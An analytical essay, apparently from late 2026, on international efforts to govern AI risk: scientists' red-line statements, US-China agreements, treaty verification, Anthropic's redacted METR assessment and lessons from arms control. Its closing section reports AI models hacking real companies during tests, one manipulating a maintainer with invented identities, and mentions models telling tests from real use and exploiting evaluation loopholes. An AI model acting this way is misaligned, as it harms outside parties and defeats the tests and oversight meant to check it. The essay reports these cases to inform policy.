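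On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is weak evidence of support, because the statement did not yet require anything of the officials and the organisers had good reason to describe the meeting favourably. But the proposal had reached the first stage of uptake, discussion by officials, almost immediately.

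### Venice, Shanghai and London

The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, turned to enforcement. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS) proposed an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. States would adopt a minimum set of precautions, including model registration and "tripwires", signs of danger that trigger a response. Experts and authorities would make emergency plans for reporting and handling incidents.

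They also proposed thresholds that would give early warning that a model was approaching a red line. If a model crossed a threshold, its developer would have to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system was unlikely to cause harm. Independent auditors would examine the developer's claims. The scientists also wanted new funds for research on safety and verification, eventually equal to a third of spending on AI research and development.

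*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' announcement, reports Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference in writing policies and regulations. He did not name a policy or a passage. Mikhail Millionshchikov made a similar claim about Pugwash in 1972. Each man was judging the success of his own group.

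The fourth dialogue met in Shanghai in July 2025. Earlier statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future danger. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the signatories now wrote that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for red lines on behaviour that outsiders could verify, and for an international body to coordinate standards. They also wanted more research on systems that are safe by design rather than made safe later.

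The Shanghai scientists had unusually good access to the Chinese government. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the statement, met a vice minister of science and technology. He and Yao also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed.

China's main AI conference opened in Shanghai the day after the dialogue ended, and its organisers released an action plan that included risk assessments, emergency response and shared safety testing. Parts of the plan resemble the Venice proposals. The new Shanghai statement is very unlikely to have influenced the plan, because the organisers would have had to rewrite it within days. The earlier statements could have influenced it, but so could many other sources, since governments and companies were already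 discussing safety tests.

In London in April 2026, the scientists concentrated on attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. They predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤*, 2026). They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds above which a model would need testing before release, and to put those thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The US and Chinese governments may find this easier to accept than the Beijing red lines, because both want to keep such capabilities from terrorists, whatever they think of limits on their own laboratories.

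### A deadline at the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual session, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The call had more than 200 prominent signatories at first and now has over 300, including Bengio, Hinton and the other three founders of IDAIS, as well as Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspection agency.

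The campaign does not endorse any particular red lines. The organisers give examples of forbidden uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and of forbidden behaviour, such as self-replication without permission, which they say Chinese and American scientists have agreed should be off limits. Leaving the list open probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it gave governments no text to accept or reject. The whaling commission's scientists left governments in much the same position in the 1950s.

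The organisers' detailed plan was also more modest than their public demand. They hoped states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce a clearer set. That dialogue was due to open in Geneva on 6 July, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). By the end of the year, the organisers wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments launching them. Either would have begun work on a treaty, but enforceable rules would still have been a long way off.

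By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the signatories asked for. In September, more than 27 national leaders endorsed a statement that humans should keep control of AI. The campaign's two managing organisations welcomed it in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), but urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now", which suggests that none were under way. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Even if they do, the framework may come almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

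There are signs that officials are discussing the proposal, which is the first stage of uptake. The organisers have held six workshops in five countries and worked with diplomats from more than twenty. They report that every workshop independently identified the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The agreement may be real, but participants had probably read the campaign's examples, so "independently" seems too strong. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

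The organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, among others, to show that a treaty is possible. They do not mention failures such as the 1946 plan for atomic energy, which also had the backing of eminent scientists and a great power.

### Pugwash and the Rome Declaration

In July 2026, Pugwash helped organise a three-day meeting on AI and nuclear war at the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, AI company representatives and religious leaders attended. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, the organisers launched the Rome Declaration on the last day. The declaration contains six principles on international competition over AI, nuclear weapons and military technology.

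Pugwash's leaders had largely given up public declarations in the 1960s. A declaration made more sense in Rome, because one of the assembly's aims was to raise public awareness. But nuclear powers will find this one hard to adopt, because its opening rejects the belief that lasting security can rest on "the permanent threat of mutual destruction". The American and Soviet scientists who accepted deterrence in the 1960s probably found it easier to get a hearing from their governments.

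### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House summary. This political statement does not legally bind either country, and the two leaders did not agree on any means of verification.

The presidents also left "human control" undefined, so a government could let software analyse radar warnings and recommend a launch, and still say that a human had made the decision. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes the two countries as having already agreed on a ban that covers "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as launch authority, but the presidents' sentence mentions only the decision to use the weapons.

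This wording more plausibly came from Track II talks on AI and national security than from IDAIS. The Brookings Institution (an American research institute) and Tsinghua University had held these talks since 2019. Fu Ying, who played a leading part in them, had spent her career in the Chinese foreign ministry and could presumably still reach people there. IDAIS is a poor candidate because its red lines did not cover nuclear launch, although its participants had met in Beijing eight months earlier and in Venice two months earlier.

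However, the American government had already promised, in the Defense Department's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Biden's officials therefore did not need private talks to give them the idea. The talks could have made more difference in Beijing, by persuading Chinese officials that a joint statement was worth making. The order of events is consistent with this but does not show that it happened. Better evidence would be a Chinese memorandum written before the Lima meeting, or testimony from someone who helped to draft the sentence.

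### The channel for AI incidents

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the plan in separate statements on 26 September and planned a dialogue on AI for November.

Several unofficial groups had already suggested something similar. In 2024, the Venice scientists called for plans for reporting incidents. In July 2025, Concordia AI and several American, British and Chinese institutes held a private workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. The London scientists wrote in April 2026 that arrangements for the leading AI powers to share information about cyber threats were "essential".

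The closest match came from American and Chinese security experts who had taken part in Track II talks. On 17 September, nine days before the announcement, The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) described their recommendations. Jiang, an expert from Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worried that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

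The recommendations may have reached officials long before they reached the newspapers, since the talks were meant to inform policy. But governments were also working on the subject themselves. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), AI came up when the presidents met in Beijing in May. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on official talks about AI on 21 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced their plans for an incident line before the leaders met in Washington.

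The wording and purpose match only loosely. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), the White House called it a "bilateral communication channel", a phrase too common to trace to any one source. Jiang wanted a military hotline, but the governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on military crises. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, later said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, which could include an accident at a company with no military connection.

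As of early December, the channel is an announced plan. Kelly and colleagues note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the governments intended to create, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

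### Humans in military decisions

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relies on this one official's account of the understanding and quotes no joint text.

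Bessent described the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could apply to an automatic gun on a ship choosing which incoming missile to shoot. The second might apply only to the order that begins an attack, which would let AI choose targets afterwards.

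Jiang had warned about this kind of ambiguity two months earlier, urging both governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" meant so that they could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The organisers of the Global Call had also used that phrase in their example about autonomous weapons. Bessent's word, "involved", is much weaker, because someone who approves a list of targets without reading it is still involved. The unofficial proposals came first, but the wording does not suggest that the presidents drew on them. The presidents may instead have extended the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to other military decisions.

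### The mandate on autonomous weapons

On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draw up a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

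A group of roboticists, philosophers and physicists founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013. That process was a decade old when the Ditchley scientists first met, so neither IDAIS nor the Global Call can have started it. The Call's organisers may have added some pressure near the end, since several of the governments they worked with also take part in the UN talks.

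Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many governments, researchers and military lawyers have since adopted it. If the experts' text eventually includes the phrase, that would be weak evidence that the scientists and campaigners who have used it persuaded governments.

### How far the proposals have travelled

The table shows the furthest stage each proposal had reached by early December 2026, whoever was responsible for getting it there.

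| Proposal | Stage reached | Closest official step |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on self-replication, power-seeking and deception (Beijing, 2024) | Discussed by officials | General statements that humans must control AI |
| Enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 (Global Call) | Discussed by officials | The same general statements |
| Six principles on AI and nuclear weapons (Rome Declaration) | Published, with discussion by officials not established | None that can be tied to it |
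| Human control of nuclear launch | Adopted as a position in Washington and Beijing | Biden-Xi statement, 2024 |
| Direct contact over AI incidents | Adopted as a position in Washington and Beijing | Planned US-China channel |
| Human control of other military decisions | Adopted in both capitals, if Bessent's account is right | Trump-Xi understanding |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Adopted by many governments, with drafting about to begin | UN mandate |

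None of these proposals has become treaty text. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains nothing like the Beijing red lines.

Proposals on military uses and communication between governments have progressed furthest, while proposals to limit what developers may build remain at the first stage. This fits the bargaining explanation for earlier failures, since a government gives up very little by promising to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons. The News International reports that both governments are wary of measures that could slow their own technological development, and that Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage.

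The better evidence that internationally shared ideas about AI safety have influenced government comes from China. In February 2025, several leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and a senior planning official later confirmed that they had government support. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls its creation a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and an example of how ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. Yao and another IDAIS participant, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, spoke at the association's first major public event. This overlap suggests one way the dialogues' ideas could have reached the association, although the experts could also have developed them through journals and their own research. When Carnegie's researchers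 wrote, they were still unsure how much influence the association had in China.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements in its footnotes. Whoever prepared the report knew about the statements, but citing them does not commit any government to what they propose.

Xi's language has also moved closer to the scientists'. In a speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time in public. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubts that he meant what AI safety researchers mean, which is systems acting against their designers' intentions. An essay published the day before in the party's main theoretical journal used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. Historians have similar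 difficulty establishing what Soviet officials meant by "strategic stability".

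## How AI differs from the earlier cases

Matthijs Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), draws three lessons from the history of nuclear weapons. States can slow the spread of a weapon by building a norm against it into institutions. Organised epistemic communities can "effectively catalyze arms control". And many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise when parts of a complex system interact in unforeseen ways. Maas concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

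The point about accidents applies directly to the promises Washington and Beijing made in 2024 and 2026, because a person who approves an action cannot correct a fault they cannot see. The claim about experts is less certain. Its obvious example is the ABM Treaty, but nobody has shown that scientists were decisive in changing Soviet policy.

Maas accepts that AI and nuclear weapons differ in important ways. McNamara (2024) reports in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that some analysts go further and call nuclear analogies an irrelevant distraction from what is new about AI. Whether they are right depends on how much experts agree, what inspectors could check, who holds the evidence, how much time there is and how many parties a treaty would need.

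### What AI researchers agree on

One question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, defends the result in its *FAQ* against the objection that it depends on wording. The survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and the median was 5 percent for three of the questions and 10 percent for the other.

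A University College London survey of researchers in more than 90 countries seems to contradict this. It asked, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4 percent of 3,718 answers named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent.

The two results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance and is certain that AI will generate fake news may reasonably name fake news as the main worry. But the second survey may better predict how researchers will behave, since people tend to campaign about what worries them most.

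Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. They put the chance at 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, or 12 percent with practical, affordable precautions. A "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less than extinction.

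The experts agreed much less about priorities. When each chose three top concerns from the 24 risks, the most common choice, the category of weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8 percent of the lists. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5 percent. They came closer to consensus on who should act, and gave the main responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

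Governments also have a formal assessment to draw on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm, but it recommends no policy. The nominating countries include China but not the United States, so the report is a weaker basis for negotiation than the ozone assessment that American and European agencies sponsored together.

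A United Nations scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The same month, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) set out what researchers should study, including how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. A research agenda is easier to agree on than a limit because it doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

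By Haas's definition, AI researchers as a whole are a profession, not an epistemic community. But the same was true of physicists in 1960, and the American arms control community never agreed on why wars happen. Official forecasts of ozone loss also varied widely before the Montreal Protocol. A treaty needs experts to agree on a particular rule, and the scientists who signed the Beijing red lines did. But they came by invitation, so a government that dislikes the rule can easily find eminent researchers who never endorsed it. The surveys are also old for this field, since all three sets of answers predate the events of 2026.

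### What inspectors could see

Governments have more than fifty years of experience in checking nuclear agreements but no comparable experience with AI. Over a dozen of the nuclear agreements required verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds only two other major arms control agreements since the Second World War that did, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that is now abandoned.

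An AI model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, but someone can copy the finished weights onto a portable drive. The chips and data centres are therefore much easier to monitor than the model.

| Object | What outsiders can observe | What they would miss without access |
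|---|---|---|
| Chips | The few factories that make the most advanced ones, and declared sales | Smuggled or resold chips |
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, often by satellite | What the computers are doing |
| Training runs | At most, hints from electricity use | The purpose, data, method and amount of computation |
| Model behaviour | Responses and actions of models they can use | Unreleased models, secret copies and abilities that tests fail to reveal |

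In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights held in their memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how they had produced those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build a large secret stockpile.

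Suppose, with invented figures, that a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors examine the records of *n* chips chosen at random. Since 99 percent of the chips are innocent, the chance of missing the violation is

0.99ⁿ

If inspectors examine 300 chips, the chance that they miss the cheating is about 5 percent, so a small team could probably catch it. But if better methods make training three times as efficient every year, the same run needs only about 370 chips after three years, and inspectors would have to examine about 8,100 to be equally confident. If the country never declared the chips it used, no amount of sampling would find them.

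*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the computing power used in training and gathering large groups of chips in places that inspectors can monitor. It also proposes restricting some research, partly because more efficient training would otherwise undermine the limit. The research restrictions would be much harder to check, since a new training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics.

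Testing a model's behaviour avoids some of these problems, but testers could miss a dangerous ability because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Soviet or American engineers might muffle a nuclear explosion, but the bomb could not respond to a seismometer.

Governments have nevertheless accepted treaties they could only partly verify. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles, for example, limited launchers but not warheads. A limit on large data centres could work similarly, but it would be less durable. A missile still needed a launcher, whereas a finished model can run on far fewer chips than training it required.

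Verification methods may also improve, as seismic monitoring did. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls on AI researchers to help lead arms control research, including work on verification. They would be most useful if they could test a verification system on real data centres before diplomats had to decide whether to trust it.

### Anthropic's redactions

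In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. An index of benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

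Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said the information could accelerate other developers. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

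Public statements about AI progress can leave out details that outside reviewers see in private. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

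The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

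A British House of Commons committee asked for the full METR report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that the company's reasoning reinforced fears that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

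Anthropic's secrecy serves its commercial interest, but the safety argument for it has some merit. If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. The ozone scientists did not face this dilemma, because they could measure the chlorine themselves and their results did not help anyone make CFCs.

Many nuclear scientists also worked for institutions with a stake in the result, and much of their evidence was secret. But the governments that kept those secrets were the ones negotiating. A government negotiating over AI may depend on evidence that a company has chosen not to share with it.

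This is probably the easiest difference to reduce, because governments can require companies to disclose information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Officials could read the evidence in confidence, much as chemical inspectors learned to check factories without publishing trade secrets. Officials would still need experts to interpret it, and many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies or may want to. METR disclosed that one of its team members had received a job offer from Anthropic during the process and declined it.

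### Treaty time and AI time

The earlier treaties were signed five to thirteen years after an early expert proposal, though the interval depends on which proposal one counts. The table uses the 1958 Geneva experts' monitoring plan for the test ban, the Udaipur paper for missile defences, the 1963 call for talks on biological disarmament, and Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs. For governments, it uses the first official proposal that closely resembled the final agreement.

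| Treaty | Expert proposal | Government proposal | Signature | Years from experts | Years from government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1958 | August 1962 | August 1963 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| ABM Treaty | January 1964 | April 1970 | May 1972 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | September 1963 | August 1968 | April 1972 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | November 1986 | September 1987 | 13.2 | 0.9 |

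The median time from the experts' proposal to a signed treaty is about eight and a half years. At that pace, governments would sign a treaty based on the Beijing red lines of March 2024 in late 2032. This comparison is optimistic because it leaves out every proposal that failed. The Geneva plan was also meant for a complete test ban, which governments did not sign until 1996.

Some forecasters expect drastic changes in AI much sooner. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, which has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and research plausibly close to full automation by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

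These forecasts could be wrong. Bot Mutiny notes METR's finding that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. In February, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress would slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate sharply before 2030. But if progress merely stays at twice its earlier rate, an eight-and-a-half-year negotiation would span 17 years of progress at the old rate, and the resulting rules could cover systems that are no longer in use.

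The last column of the table is more encouraging. Most of the delay came before a government had made a similar proposal, and signature then followed within one to four years. At that speed, a government that offered a draft in December 2026 might have a signed treaty between late 2027 and the summer of 2030. But governments made the earlier proposals after years of discussion, which probably helped them finish quickly, and a draft on AI would start with less preparation.

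Governments can also agree first on how to update the rules, as they did for ozone. This suits AI better than a fixed list of limits, provided experts can see enough evidence to recommend changes.

### Copying the risk reduction centres

An arrangement for sharing warnings could come sooner than a limit on AI development. Some proposals for AI would copy the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in Washington and Moscow. The centres were meant to exchange standard notices, such as advance warning of missile launches, and did not replace the hotline between leaders. In November 1985 the two governments agreed to study the idea, and they signed the agreement to create the centres less than two years later, on 15 September 1987.

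The centres are a useful model because routine messages give staff practice before a crisis. They also avoid the arguments that divide AI experts. Two governments can agree to report a dangerous malfunction even if they disagree about the chance of human extinction, and neither has to stop building anything.

The analogy is weaker for deciding what to report. A missile launch is easy to define, and the armed forces know when they plan one. An AI incident may go unnoticed for weeks, and a company will often learn of it before the government does. An AI centre would therefore need a definition of a reportable incident and national laws requiring companies to report incidents promptly. Without them, officials could lack the information to send through the fast channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026.

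Governments might also hesitate to send a warning that revealed a weakness in their networks or an ability their rivals did not know about. A notice of a missile test usually reveals less, since rivals' satellites and radar would probably detect the launch anyway.

### Two governments, many firms

The ABM Treaty needed the consent of two governments, each of which controlled its own missiles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that halting the race to build AI far beyond human abilities would take coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". Saeri and colleagues explain that companies are unlikely to manage this alone because a developer that slows down bears the losses itself, while everyone shares the benefit. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025,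 but most of the measures in use were still voluntary.

Military uses of AI bring in more parties. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think a ban on all military uses is probably infeasible but that states may be able to agree on limits in specific cases. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes between whether states want a limit and whether they could make it work. States are more likely to want one if a weapon seems horrible or destabilising and has little military value. AI as a whole fits these conditions poorly, since armed forces expect it to help with almost everything. Letting software launch nuclear weapons is an exception, because few commanders would gain much from it and the possible harm is obvious.

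The biggest difference from the earlier cases is that people can download some AI models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, change it and often remove its safeguards. A government can destroy its stocks of germ weapons, but it cannot recall a file that people in dozens of countries have already copied.

In December 2026, however, the best downloadable models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, and a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can afford to train frontier models. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover most of the newest systems. Each government would impose the rules on its own companies, as governments did with CFC producers.

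Such an agreement would control when dangerous abilities first appeared and how long only a few companies had them. It could not keep them scarce permanently, because cheaper training would let other countries and smaller firms catch up. The United States and China would have to bring in more parties before that happened, or use the delay to strengthen defences against attacks they would later be unable to prevent.

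### The break-ins during tests

The Antarctic ozone hole alarmed governments before scientists had settled its cause. A series of incidents at AI developers in 2026 might have a similar effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

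Meta also confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed that Gemini hacked three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). In a separate British government test, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny. The UK AI Security Institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

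The incidents have some value as shared evidence because they involved several companies and took place outside the laboratory, and because a company that admits its model entered someone else's network has little reason to exaggerate. They are also relevant to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Governments do not have to agree about superintelligence to see that AI models should not enter other people's networks without permission.

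But people can draw different lessons from the same facts. Someone who doubts the larger danger can blame the engineers who left a test connected to the internet and told the model that nothing was real. Anthropic accepts there was an error, but it also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Both explanations may be correct, and they call for different remedies. Better test procedures would prevent an accidental connection, but they would not stop a model from behaving recklessly when someone connects it on purpose.

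Outsiders have begun to investigate. METR published a short independent study of how AI agents behaved in another hacking incident, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July, METR also described what a thorough outside investigation should ask and what access investigators might need. METR's *Updates* records that in September its president gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident and on patterns across the industry.

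Chinese and American scientists could go further and repeat the tests together in a sealed copy of the internet. They could give every model the same task, gradually add evidence that the systems were real, and record when each model stopped. The comparison of ozone models at Würzburg resolved a dispute in a similar way. If American and Chinese models both carried on despite clear evidence, neither government could easily dismiss the problem as the other side's bad engineering. If most models stopped, that would strengthen the case for blaming the test procedures.

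The companies would have to supply the models and the original records, and each government would worry about teaching the other's experts how to break into networks. Public pressure is also weaker than it was after the Bravo test of 1954. The break-ins of 2026 have so far led to company reports, news stories and a Senate inquiry, but most people could not name a victim.
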